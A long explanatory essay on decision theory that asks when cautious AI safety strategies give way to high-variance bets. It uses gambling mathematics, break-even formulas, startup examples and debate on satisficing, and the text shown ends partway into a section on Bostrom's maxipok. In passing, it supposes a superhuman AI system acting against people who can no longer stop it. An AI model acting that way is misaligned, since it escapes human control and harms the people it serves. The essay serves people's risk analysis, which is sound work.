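# When cautious AI safety strategies are not enough and high-variance bets become rational

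## The question, and what "cautious" and "high-variance" mean

A common rule of thumb is that a startup on course to run out of money should make high-variance bets, which might turn out very well or very badly, while one on course to survive should not stake much of its value on them, even when they are favourable on average. Some people in AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, reason the same way about their own work. They argue that if careful, incremental safety work is going to fail, a bold plan may be the better choice even though it will probably fail too. The question is when that argument holds, and for which actors.

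### The startup rule

The usual terms, "default alive" and "default dead", come from the startup investor Paul Graham (2015). A company is default alive if, with constant expenses and revenue growing as it has in recent months, it will reach profitability on the money it has left. Otherwise it is default dead. Half the founders Graham talks to do not know which describes their company.

Graham advises default-dead companies to fix ordinary problems rather than gamble. He suggests they stop hiring so fast and improve a product that customers find only moderately appealing. He saves ambitious new ideas for companies that are default alive. He associates "kill-or-cure" strategies with venture capitalists, who own pieces of many companies and can tolerate losing most of them, whereas a founder has one company and wants it to survive. So even for a startup, a bad forecast is a reason to try ordinary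 repairs before making a risky bet.

People usually illustrate the rule with a story about Federal Express, now FedEx. Priceonomics retells it from the memoir of Roger Frock, the company's chief operating officer in the early 1970s. The company had $5,000 left and needed $24,000 for the coming week's fuel, which it had to pay for in advance every Monday. The founder, Fred Smith, had just failed to get money from the defence contractor General Dynamics. Instead of going home, he flew to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack. On Monday, Frock found $32,000 in the account. When he asked how Smith could have taken the last $5,000, Smith answered, "What difference did it make?", since the planes could not have flown without fuel anyway.

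Blackjack favours the casino, so the trip was a bad bet financially. Even at fair odds, no strategy could turn $5,000 into $24,000 more than about 21% of the time (5,000 divided by 24,000). But the fleet would be grounded whether the company had $5,000 or nothing, so a one-in-five chance of flying looks good by comparison.

The story supports the rule less strongly than its fame suggests. Only Smith knew the full details, and people don't retell stories about founders who lost their last $5,000. The winnings also kept the company going for just one week. It survived the following months because employees delayed cashing their paychecks and favourable reports from potential investors made it easier to borrow, until $24.5 million in new funding and a $27.5 million loan arrived.

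### Default path, threshold and expected value

The default path is what happens if an actor keeps to its present, cautious course. A cautious strategy has a narrow range of likely results because its steps are familiar and mostly reversible, such as testing each new AI model a little more thoroughly than the last. A high-variance bet has a wide range, with some results much better than the cautious strategy could produce and some much worse. The success threshold is the level below which performance counts as failure, which for Federal Express that weekend was $24,000.

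Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a safety programme earns a score out of 100 for how well it keeps a powerful AI system under control, and two strategies are on offer:

| Strategy | Possible scores | Average score | Chance of reaching 45 | Chance of reaching 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 or 60, equally likely | 55 | 100% | 0% |
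| High-variance bet | 10 (80% likely) or 100 (20% likely) | 28 | 20% | 20% |

With a threshold of 45, the cautious strategy is certain to succeed, and taking the bet gives that up. With a threshold of 70, the cautious strategy is certain to fail and only the bet can succeed, although its average score is about half as high. Choosing the bet in that case is consistent with maximizing expected value. If a score of 70 or more is worth 1 and anything lower is worth 0, the bet has an expected value of 0.2 and the cautious strategy has an expected value of 0. Much of the argument about "negative expected value" gambles comes from people averaging different things, such as the score and the value of the outcome.

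The argument therefore holds only if the threshold is real. A LessWrong post, *down by 30*, describes an American football team that trails by 30 points with eight minutes left. The defence will concede easy ten-yard passes, which feel like progress but lead to perhaps two touchdowns when the team needs four. Long passes may fail 95% of the time, but they are the only way to win. The writer concedes that coaches seldom play like this and may be right not to, since in the middle of a season it can be wiser to protect the players and accept the loss. Losing by 14 also looks better than losing by 30, at least for the coach. The argument depends partly on whether AI has any equivalent of a loss by 14, a failure that leaves people better off than a worse failure would.

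### Spread, odds and stakes

The word "risk" has too many meanings to use here without distinguishing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five in common technical use, including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the event's severity. Finance adds another, the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely returns scatter around their average. Choosing between strategies requires separate names for three quantities: spread, the distance between a strategy's good and bad results; odds, the chance that it works; and stakes, what the actor loses if it does not.

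A long shot is a high-variance bet whose failure leaves most other options open. For example, two researchers might spend three years on an unorthodox theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their odds of success might be one in fifty, but if they failed, the loss would be modest. It would amount to their salaries and three years of their careers, and everyone else's research would go on.

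Suppose a developer releases a system far more capable than any human, relying on an alignment technique that nobody has been able to test at that level of ability. The developer might put the odds of success at 80%, compared with the theorists' 2%. But if the technique fails, the system may act against people who can no longer stop it, and nobody gets to try a different technique. This is an all-in gamble, meaning a high-variance bet whose failure ends the other options. Someone who compares only the odds of success will rank the developer's plan above the theorists', even though it is the worse bet.

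A bet can change category as more people make it. An unorthodox theory may be a harmless long shot when two people work on it, but if every safety researcher left to work on it and it failed, the field would lose years that it might not get back. That would be close to an all-in gamble. An actor's beliefs about its remaining options also matter. Smith's reply to Frock amounts to a claim that he had no other options to lose, and he may have been right about the fuel bill. But an actor who makes the same claim wrongly turns a recoverable position into an unrecoverable one.

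### Two senses of "cautious"

To some people "cautious" means changing little: carry on with what is familiar, and expect the future to look much like the past. To others it means leaving a wide margin against disaster. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used a toll bridge to show how far apart these can be. A conservative estimate of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic. A conservative engineering plan assumes ten times the expected traffic, and most of it heavy trucks. The two assumptions differ by a factor of twenty, and both come from people being careful. (Real margins are smaller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two or three times the predicted maximum load as common for bridges.)

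Yudkowsky applied the contrast to AI. A forecaster who wants to sound sober assumes that AI will take months or years to go from human level to well beyond it, and that someone can shut down the first version if it goes wrong. A designer who wants a safety margin assumes that this will take weeks or hours, and that the first version must have no errors people cannot recover from. Yudkowsky also thought the fast scenario was more likely, so he did not assume it only as a precaution.

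A later LessWrong post, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, applies the point to decisions. A developer that acts on the prediction that AI will have modest effects is gambling on its own technology staying weak, even though the prediction may sound conservative. One commenter objected that preparing for AI that invents advanced nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will speed up its traffic a million times. The objection is fair for remote possibilities, but the writer answered that the argument concerns probabilities nearer one in ten than one in a thousand. At one in ten, preparing for the possibility seems to be ordinary engineering practice.

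The two senses of "cautious" can favor opposite actions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant thinking. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Continuing as now is cautious in the sense of changing little. A prohibition would overturn a whole industry's plans, but it is cautious in the sense of keeping a margin of safety.

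It would also be a high-variance bet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which asks whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But it also cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, soon after the statement. If some countries stop and others do not, the margin may disappear. The results of a ban could range from decades of safety to a lead for whichever developer cares least about safety, and no one has enough experience with such bans to narrow the possibilities.

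In decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a cautious person tends to choose the option with the smallest chance of the worst outcomes, even if its average outcome is somewhat worse. In the scoring example, if every score below 70 is equally disastrous, that person takes the high-variance bet. The encyclopedia distinguishes caution from pessimism, which is the belief that bad outcomes are more probable than the most plausible estimate suggests. Much of the disagreement over bold bets in AI safety is about belief. Two people can dislike danger equally and still choose opposite strategies, because only one of them expects the default path to end in disaster.

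Wide margins also have a downside. Yudkowsky warned that engineers can always make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible, and an actor who has done this may conclude too quickly that only a gamble is left. But he also advised against planning for a narrow win, because there is always one more surprise, and this advice counts against most high-variance bets.

### Whose default path?

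Developers, governments, researchers and humanity can each be on a different default path, so a gamble that makes sense for one may make no sense for another. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against $13 billion in revenue, according to Financial Times figures reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Whether OpenAI is default dead in Graham's sense also depends on its growth and cash. But a developer spending that far beyond its revenue could have strong commercial reasons to gamble that are unrelated to whether AI safety is on course to fail.

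A government may see its default path as losing a race to a rival state or allowing a disaster on its own territory. It also has tools that no company has, such as a legal ban. A safety researcher's default path may be a career of sound papers that turn out to be irrelevant to the systems that do the damage. Funders of that research, much like Graham's venture capitalists, can back fifty strange ideas and live with forty-nine failures. Humanity is in the founder's position because it has no other bets to make up for a loss. The total risk also grows as more actors gamble. If ten developers each take an independent 10% chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

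A gamble that looks reasonable for people alive today can look reckless once future generations are counted. Everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine changes radically, while humanity might last for a very long time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reasons from the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, notes that 170,000 people die every day, and argues that every available trajectory is risky. Counting all the generations that might follow makes extinction a far larger loss.

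### Good enough, and not knowing the odds

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best. It has no built-in preference for safety, though people often see it as the modest, careful alternative to maximizing. A satisficer's choice depends on where the threshold lies and how sure they want to be of reaching it. In the scoring example, a satisficer with a threshold of 45 takes the cautious strategy and stops looking, but raising the threshold to 70 leads them to take the high-variance bet if they accept a 20% chance of reaching it.

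The example also supplied exact probabilities, which nobody has for advanced AI. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* describes deep uncertainty as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the possible outcomes. AI safety has all three problems. Researchers disagree about whether alignment gets harder as systems become more capable, how likely the default path is to end in catastrophe, and how much future generations should count. RAND recommends looking for policies that do acceptably well across many plausible futures, and revising them as information comes in, instead of picking the best policy for a single forecast. That approach favours long shots over all-in gambles, because an actor can revise a plan only while other options remain.

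Different parts of the question need different kinds of evidence. Mathematics can show exactly when variance helps an actor who must clear a threshold, and philosophers have argued over whether clearing one is a sensible aim. Formal methods for deep uncertainty, and the planning cases in which officials have used them, offer ways to choose without agreed probabilities. Researchers use models of AI timing and races to work out what follows from assumed levels of danger and rates of progress. Experiments and field records show how people, animals and AI models gamble when they are behind, which may be very different from how they should. Whether the cautious path in AI safety is failing is a factual question that can be answered only by observing current AI systems and their developers. The proposed bets need to be compared one by one because only some are long shots.

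## Why a success threshold can make variance valuable

In the earlier scoring example, each strategy had only two possible results. It is more realistic for each strategy's scores to follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, where about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose the cautious strategy averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10, while the high-variance bet averages 35 with a standard deviation of 25.

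| Success threshold | Cautious strategy succeeds | High-variance bet succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 69% | 50% |
| 43.3 | 37% | 37% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 8% |

The chance of success depends on how many standard deviations separate the threshold from the average. A threshold of 70 is three standard deviations above the cautious strategy's average, so if results follow a bell curve, that strategy reaches it about once in 740 tries. It is only 1.4 standard deviations above the bet's average, so the bet reaches it about once in twelve tries. The two strategies are equally likely to succeed at a threshold of 43.3, which is a third of a standard deviation above both averages.

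At a threshold of 42, the cautious strategy succeeds 42% of the time and the bet 39%, so the cautious strategy is the better choice even though it will probably fail. Reading the startup rule as "gamble once you are more likely to fail than to succeed" would therefore lead to the wrong choice here.

The switch point depends on how much average performance the bet gives up for its extra spread. This bet gives up 5 points of average to gain 15 points of standard deviation, a ratio of one to three, so it is the better choice only when the threshold is more than a third of the cautious strategy's standard deviation above that strategy's average. A bet with the same spread and no loss of average would be better once the cautious strategy's chance of success fell below 50%. If the bet averaged only 25, it would give up 15 points to gain 15, and would be better only once that chance fell below 16%.

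MacIver (2014), in *Another take on high variance strategies*, derived a rule for small changes to a single strategy. When the success threshold is more than one standard deviation above the average, increasing the spread by a point helps more than raising the average by a point. When the threshold is closer than that, raising the average helps more. The rule is the same however many people are trying. It assumes that both changes take equal effort, and nobody has measured how much effort either takes in AI safety.

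The 0.1% in the table also depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme results very rare. If incremental safety work has even a 5% chance of an unexpected breakthrough, the bet's advantage at a threshold of 70 shrinks from about sixtyfold to less than twofold.

### Bold play

A gambler who can bet repeatedly has to decide how much to stake each round. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage solved the basic version of this problem in 1965, and Siegrist works through their results in *How to Gamble If You Must*. In this version, the gambler wins or loses the amount staked, has the same chance of winning every round, and stops on reaching a target or going broke. If the chance of winning is one half or less, no strategy is more likely to reach the target than bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

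In American roulette, a bet on red wins on 18 of the 38 pockets. A gambler who wants to turn 20 units into 40 and stakes all 20 on one bet succeeds 47% of the time. One who bets a single unit at a time succeeds about 11% of the time. The casino keeps about 5% of the money staked on average, and the second gambler stakes about 300 units over about 300 rounds, while the first stakes only 20. The second gambler therefore loses more on average, even though small bets feel safer because no single loss matters much.

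Fred Smith, the founder of Federal Express, needed to turn $5,000 into $24,000. He played blackjack, but suppose he had made even-money bets at roulette odds. Bold play would have meant betting $5,000, then $10,000, then the last $4,000 he needed. This would have worked about 18% of the time, including the times he lost the $4,000 bet and reached $24,000 by betting the $16,000 he had left. Betting $1,000 at a time would have worked about 6% of the time.

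In a favourable game the advice reverses, and the smallest permitted bet gives the best chance of reaching the target. *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a gambler who wins 60% of rounds and wants to turn $100 into $200. Betting the whole $100 at once succeeds 60% of the time. Staking about a tenth of the current fortune each round succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes about 45 rounds on average. Betting a dollar at a time is safer still, but takes about 500 rounds.

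*Continuous-Time Red and Black* gives one rule for both favorable and unfavorable games in which a player can adjust the stakes at every instant. To maximize the chance of reaching the goal, the player should maximize average progress divided by variance. When average progress is negative, a large variance brings that ratio closer to zero, so big bets are best. When average progress is positive, a small variance makes the ratio larger, so small bets are best.

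In the bell-curve example, which allows a single attempt, the case for variance depends on how far the threshold is above the average. With unlimited attempts, it depends on whether ordinary steps gain or lose ground. This matters for AI safety because a research field that is far behind but gaining has no reason to gamble if it has enough time.

With a deadline, the gambler's distance from the goal matters again. Ekhad and Zeilberger work backwards from the last round to find the best stake for each combination of money and time left. With one round left, the gambler with $100 must stake all of it and has a 60% chance of reaching the goal. With three rounds left, staking $50 first and then adjusting to the result raises the chance to about 65%. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* shows that bold play is still best in an unfavourable game when playing time is limited, at least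 where the player can adjust continuously.

### Where bold play stops being best

Fairly small changes to the casino's rules, such as a limit on bet size, can overturn the theorem. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) showed that always staking the maximum is not necessarily best under such a limit, and *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) extended the result and explained why it holds. Suppose the goal is 100 units, the limit is 30, and the gambler has 49. Staking 30 and losing leaves 19, and three wins in a row then bring 38, 68 and 98, just short of the goal. Staking 29 and losing leaves 20, and the same three wins bring 40, 70 and 100. When wins are rare enough, avoiding the need for a fourth win is worth more than the extra unit the larger stake could win. Likewise, any actor who cannot commit everything in one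 step should keep enough back from the first bet to recover from losing it.

Bold play can also stop being the best strategy when the target keeps rising. Chen, Shepp and Zame (2004), in *A bold strategy is not always optimal in the presence of inflation*, imagine a gambler who wants to buy a house whose price rises every day. They found that the rising price sometimes weakens the case for bold play, even though it adds urgency. Chen, Shepp and colleagues, in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, retell the problem with a man who has $20,000 and will be killed at dawn unless he repays a loan shark $100,000, a debt that grows with every bet he places. Bold play may not give him the best chance if a winning bet pays more than its stake and the debt grows steeply. At payouts of two to one, the known cases where it isn't optimal start when the debt grows by half with each bet. If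 a win pays less than the stake and he wins no more than half the time, bold play is still his best chance.

The gambler may also be able to choose the odds. Yao, in *Explicit Optimal Strategy for the Vardi Casino with Limited Playing Time*, analyses a casino that offers every possible payout, all with the same average loss per dollar. The best plan is to make a series of small bets at long odds, each big enough to reach the goal if it wins, and stop at the first win. Someone with 50 units who needs 100 and can play ten times would start by staking about 3.6 units at odds of about 14 to 1. With roulette's house edge, the series succeeds 48.1% of the time, against 47.4% for one bet of everything at even odds. The gain comes from stopping early, because the casino gets no cut of money the gambler never stakes. The gain is larger when the house edge is larger. If the casino keeps half of every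 dollar staked on average, the single bet succeeds 25% of the time and a long series up to 29%.

A sequence of long shots can do better than an all-in gamble on the same terms, but trying them one after another takes time, and waiting may do harm. Grigorescu, Chen and Shepp, in *Optimal Strategy for the Vardi Casino with Interest Payments*, add inflation to the same casino, so that even sitting out a round costs money. They found a critical fortune below which the gambler should stake everything and above which a more careful series of bets is better. With roulette's house edge, their formula puts the critical fortune at about 16% of the goal when inflation is 1% a round, and at about 51% when it is 5%. When inflation is about 23% or higher, the gambler should always stake everything.

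An investor who places several bets at once must also choose how far to spread the money. Fokkink, Meester and Pelekis (2023), in *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets*, study a venture capitalist dividing a fund among startups. Suppose each startup has an independent 20% chance of returning ten times the money put in. The fund doubles on average, so an investor who needs only one and a half times the original sum can make success almost certain by spreading the money over very many startups. An investor who needs five times the original sum should put half in each of two startups, which works 36% of the time because either one succeeding is enough. Spreading the money evenly over ten works only 3% of the time. Putting it all in one works 20% of the time, because the investor gives up a second chance of success in exchange for a larger return than needed.

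Research funders may be better placed than that investor, since one breakthrough can be enough. Fifty independent ideas, each with a one-in-fifty chance, give a 64% chance of at least one success. If they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be far lower.

All these gamblers know their odds. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1973) considers a gambler who doesn't, and whose game may be favourable or unfavourable. It gives a strategy that comes as close as desired to the best possible result in either case. The gambler plays almost boldly but always holds back a small reserve, and bets tiny amounts if only the reserve is left.

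Suppose a gambler is halfway to the goal and thinks the chance of winning each round is equally likely to be 18/38 or 20/38. Staking everything on one bet succeeds 50% of the time. If the gambler instead keeps a tiny reserve and bets the rest, the chance of success is still about 47% if the game is unfavourable. If the game is favourable, patient betting will eventually turn even that reserve into the full amount, so the overall chance is close to 74%. An actor who is unsure whether its ordinary work is moving it toward or away from its goal has a similar reason to keep a reserve, even one that looks too small to matter.

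The result holds only if the gambler has unlimited time and can bet any amount. When bets must be whole units, Berry and colleagues found that the gambler can no longer ignore uncertainty about the chance of winning. In one example, the gambler has 5 units, needs 8, and has either a 1/4 or a 3/4 chance of winning each round. If the gambler knows which chance applies, betting one unit is optimal in either case. If the gambler doesn't know and the two are equally likely, the best bet is three units.

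### S-shaped success curves

Nobody knows how well an alignment technique has to work to be good enough, whereas a casino target is a known number. Each level of performance therefore has some probability of being sufficient. If uncertainty about the threshold follows a bell curve, that probability rises with performance along an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at low performance, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again at the top.

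The lower half of the S is convex, so each extra point of performance adds more than the one before. Suppose our estimate of the threshold is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A guaranteed score of 40 meets the threshold about 2% of the time. A coin flip between 30 and 50 has the same average score but succeeds 8% of the time, because gaining ten points raises the chance of success much more than losing ten lowers it. The upper half is concave, so the effect reverses. A guaranteed score of 80 succeeds 98% of the time, while a coin flip between 70 and 90 succeeds only 92% of the time.

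Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, point out that the shape of the curve depends on what a person believes about the target. Someone who thinks the lowest targets are the most likely has a curve that is concave throughout, so they never gain from more variance at the same average.

Uncertainty about the threshold can also remove the case for a bet. In the bell-curve example with a threshold of 70, the cautious strategy succeeded 0.1% of the time and the bet 8%. If 70 is only a best guess, with a standard deviation of 15, the chances become 5% and 12%. With a standard deviation of 40, both are about 23%, and the cautious strategy is very slightly ahead. People who argue for a bold plan because careful work cannot possibly be enough are assuming they know fairly precisely how much would be enough.

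These calculations assume that the choice of strategy does not move the threshold, and Bordley and LiCalzi show that they can fail if it does. A developer that takes a bold step in capabilities may also raise the standard its safety measures have to meet. For a company trailing in a race, the threshold is the leader's position, which may change in response to what the company does.

The idea of an S-shaped curve entered AI safety largely through *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. On a logistic curve, equal improvements multiply the odds of success by the same factor, and Yudkowsky later proposed judging plans by their effect on the logarithm of the odds. One character in the dialogue remarks that rushing a careless project could cut its chance of producing a secure system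 by a factor of ten, "all the way from 0.0% to 0.0%". That project was doomed anyway, but anyone who believes they are on the flat lower end of the curve will think a reckless step barely lowers their chance of success. If they are wrong and the true chance is 30%, dividing the odds by ten reduces it to about 4%.

### The break-even condition

Whether a bet is better than the cautious path depends on three quantities. The cautious path has a chance of success *s*, and the bet has a chance *b*. If the bet fails, the actor may still be able to return to the cautious path with a fraction *r* of its original chance. This fraction is 0 for an all-in gamble and close to 1 for a long shot.

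An actor who bets succeeds immediately with probability *b*. With probability 1 − *b* the bet fails, and the remaining chance is *rs*. The total chance is therefore *b* + (1 − *b*)*rs*, and betting is better when this is more than *s*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

*b* > *s*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *rs*)

| Cautious path's chance (*s*) | Fraction left after a failed bet (*r*) | Bet if its chance is above |
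|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 60% | 0 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 43% |

An all-in gamble has to be more likely to succeed than the cautious path it replaces. The required probability falls as more of the cautious path's chance of success remains after a failed gamble, and it falls proportionally faster when that chance was low to begin with. If the cautious path has a 10% chance, the one-in-fifty idea from the two theorists mentioned earlier is worth trying as long as failure leaves at least 82% of that chance intact. If the cautious path has a 60% chance, failure must leave almost 99% of it. Their project would probably meet either requirement, since it takes only two people three years.

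Whether the condition holds depends heavily on how pessimistic the actor is about the cautious path. Suppose a bet has a 10% chance of success and, if it fails, halves the cautious path's chance of success. An actor who puts the cautious path's chance at 10% should accept the bet, because it needs only a 5.3% chance of success to be worth taking. But if the cautious path's true chance is 30%, the bet would need about an 18% chance, so taking it makes success less likely.

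### Why this needs no taste for risk

In the scoring example, the strategy with the better chance of success also had the higher expected value. This is true whenever there are only two possible outcomes and success is worth more than failure. If success is worth *V*, failure is worth *F*, and the chance of success is *p*, the expected value is *F* + *p*(*V* − *F*), which increases with *p*. Someone who hates risk and someone who enjoys it will therefore rank the options the same way.

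Siegrist's gamblers illustrate this because each starts with 20 units and ends with either nothing or the target of 40. The bold roulette player finishes with about 19 units on average and the one-unit bettor with about 4, so the strategy with the better chance of reaching 40 also has the better average. Both averages are below the 20 units the gamblers would have if they didn't play. Playing makes sense only because they need 40, and 20 units are as useless to them as none.

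Bordley and LiCalzi proved a more general version using Savage's standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. If a person follows those axioms, their choices can be described equally well as maximizing expected utility or as maximizing the chance of meeting an uncertain target. The two are mathematically the same when the target is independent of the choice, because the utility of a result can be read as the probability that it is good enough.

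Some people think AI alignment will almost certainly end in either clear success or clear failure. If so, the better plan is the one more likely to succeed, whether it is bold or cautious. Where that is the cautious plan, even a small increase in the chance of success can justify long delays and large sacrifices.

### Worse outcomes, and the value of waiting

Maximizing the chance of success is no longer equivalent to maximizing expected value when a bet can produce something worse than ordinary failure. Extinction would be worse if ordinary failure means an AI disaster that people survive and learn from. If ordinary failure already means extinction, a future full of suffering might be worse.

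Put success at 1 and ordinary failure at 0, and suppose the worse outcome is *h* below zero and ends all other options. If the bet has a chance *d* of causing it, while the cautious path has none, the condition becomes:

*b* > [*s*(1 − *r*) + *d*(*h* + *rs*)] / (1 − *rs*)

In the second row of the table, the cautious path has a 10% chance of success and a failed bet leaves half of that chance. If the bet also has a 10% chance of an outcome as far below ordinary failure as success is above it (*h* = 1), the bar rises from 5.3% to about 16%. With a cautious path at 60%, the same risk raises the bar from 43% to 61%. If the worse outcome is ten times as bad, no bet with a 10% chance of causing it can qualify in either case. However, the cautious path could also lead to the worse outcome. For an all-in gamble, only the difference between the two risks affects the bar, so if they are equal, the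 bar is the same as it would be without them.

The option to wait also raises the chance of success a gamble needs to be worth taking now. The break-even condition compares betting now with never betting, but an actor can often carry on cautiously, learn more, and bet later. Suppose a developer thinks its safety programme is equally likely to be sound, with a 75% chance of success, or flawed, with a 5% chance. The programme's overall chance of success is 40%, so an all-in gamble with a 50% chance looks better. But if a free and reliable test could show which kind of programme it has, the developer could keep a sound programme and gamble only if it turned out to be flawed. That plan succeeds 62.5% of the time. With the test available, gambling immediately is worthwhile only if the gamble's chance of success is above 75%, compared with 40% without it.

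Delay usually carries its own risks. If there is a 10% chance that some other disaster ends the effort during the wait, the bar for gambling now drops from 75% to about 61%, and at 20% it drops to 50%. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* similarly makes the best time for superintelligence depend on the background risk of extinction and on how quickly safety improves. The test must also produce a result while the developer can still change course. If the developer could discover that a programme was flawed only when it failed irreversibly, waiting would provide no useful information, and the bar would return to 40% or lower.

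## Good enough or best on average: the philosophical argument

The break-even condition takes the success threshold as given and doesn't address whether aiming for one is sensible. Many philosophers hold that a rational actor chooses the option with the highest expected value. Others defend satisficing, which means aiming for an outcome that is good enough. Both aims lead to the same choice when only two outcomes are possible, so the disagreement matters when success comes in degrees or when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.

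### From limited minds to an uncertain world

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe a satisficer as someone who sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time, and takes the first that meets it. Simon recommended this method because people cannot carry out the calculations that maximizing requires. On his account, satisficing is a compromise, and an agent with enough computing power should maximize instead.

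*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) defends satisficing on different grounds. It gives the example of a student choosing between half a dozen colleges. The textbook method is to list everything that matters, weight each item, score every college on each one and add up the weighted scores. But each score is a guess, so it needs a probability. The weights need probabilities too, because a seventeen-year-old who loves field biology may stop loving it. Nobody can give a meaningful probability that the student will get along with a roommate, and more computing power would not help, because the missing information is about the world.

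A student who invents the missing probabilities can still calculate which college scores best, but that college may not stay satisfactory if the numbers are wrong. Schwartz and colleagues therefore recommend robust satisficing, in which the student decides what would be good enough, then picks the college that would remain so across the widest range of errors in the estimates. Similarly, someone saving for retirement can look for the investments that would produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of those with the highest expected return.

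Schwartz and colleagues distinguish robust satisficing from planning against the worst case, because the student in their example is not insuring against the worst that could happen at college and often cannot even say what the worst would be. A robust satisficer could choose an AI strategy that ends in extinction under the most pessimistic assumptions, provided it was acceptable under more of the other assumptions than the alternatives were.

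Robust satisficing, like ordinary satisficing, can favour risky options. An investor with $50,000 and ten years until retirement needs a return of about 35% a year to reach $1 million. Government bonds will not return that much under any conditions, so if she insists on the million, she has to make a high-variance bet.

### Whether robustness hides probabilities

Critics object that robust satisficing relies on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Saying that an option works in "more" circumstances requires counting them, and counting them equally looks like treating them as equally likely.

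Schwartz and colleagues answer with the example of a student choosing between Brown and Swarthmore. Suppose Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one. Brown can lose more professors and still be acceptable, and the student can see this without estimating how likely professors are to leave. The answer works if Brown is acceptable in every case where Swarthmore is, and in some others. But suppose Brown would still be acceptable if professors left but not if fees rose, and the reverse is true of Swarthmore. The student would then have to decide which danger deserves more weight, and the obvious way is to ask which is more likely.

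Mogensen and Thorstad raise the objection against robust decision making, RAND's method of testing strategies across many simulated futures. They cite a 1972 paper by Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who measured the robustness of an initial decision by the share of acceptable outcomes it keeps within reach. The three acknowledged that using this measure is equivalent to maximizing expected value when every outcome is given the same probability, acceptable outcomes are valued at 1, and the rest are valued at 0.

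Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial solution in which the actor tests options against probability estimates instead of futures. They imagine a committee in which each member holds one estimate that the evidence allows, and the actor prefers the option that satisfies the largest share of members. The statistician Leonard Savage objected that this kind of scheme reduces to a single probability. If half the weight goes to a member who puts the chance of disaster at 10% and half to one who puts it at 30%, the actor in effect believes the chance is 20%.

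They reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one member is right. If the evidence is too thin for any precise estimate to be right, the weights measure only how much of the committee approves of an option. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. Researchers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also cannot help a method that counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

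The objection therefore seems right about methods that count futures. When each option succeeds in some futures where the other fails, these methods need some judgement of how likely those futures are. The objection does not apply when one option is acceptable in every future where the other is, and in some others as well.

### Why settle for good enough

An actor who cares about robustness could still seek the best option by choosing the one that is optimal according to the largest share of the committee. Mogensen and Thorstad argue against this by analogy with elections. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of it, one with a more generous subsidy, the 60% may split evenly and the tax wins with 40%. Under approval voting, where people vote for every option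 they find acceptable, most supporters of one combined policy would also approve of the other, so the split would do no harm.

The same thing can happen when an actor compares strategies, because anyone can divide a plan into as many versions as they like. A proposed pause in AI development could appear on a list once, or five times with different lengths, but the number of entries should not change how a pause compares with continuing development.

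Approval voting has this advantage only if the standard of acceptability stays fixed. Users of robust decision making usually measure regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one available in each future. Adding an option can therefore make an acceptable one unacceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute threshold, especially for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even after learning that nothing could have prevented it.

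They concede that beating one voting method that has no threshold is not enough, since there are others. One is to average the committee's scores for each option. If the scores are on a fixed scale, averaging is also immune to vote-splitting, and it amounts to maximizing expected value. So the analogy is a good argument against choosing whatever is most often best, but a weak one against maximizing expected value. A better reason to use a threshold would be evidence that outcomes below some level are all about equally bad and outcomes above it are all about equally good.

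### Maxipok and the shape of the future

"Maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known rule for reducing existential risk, relies on the future having roughly that shape. Under this rule of thumb, people trying to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK" outcome, which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

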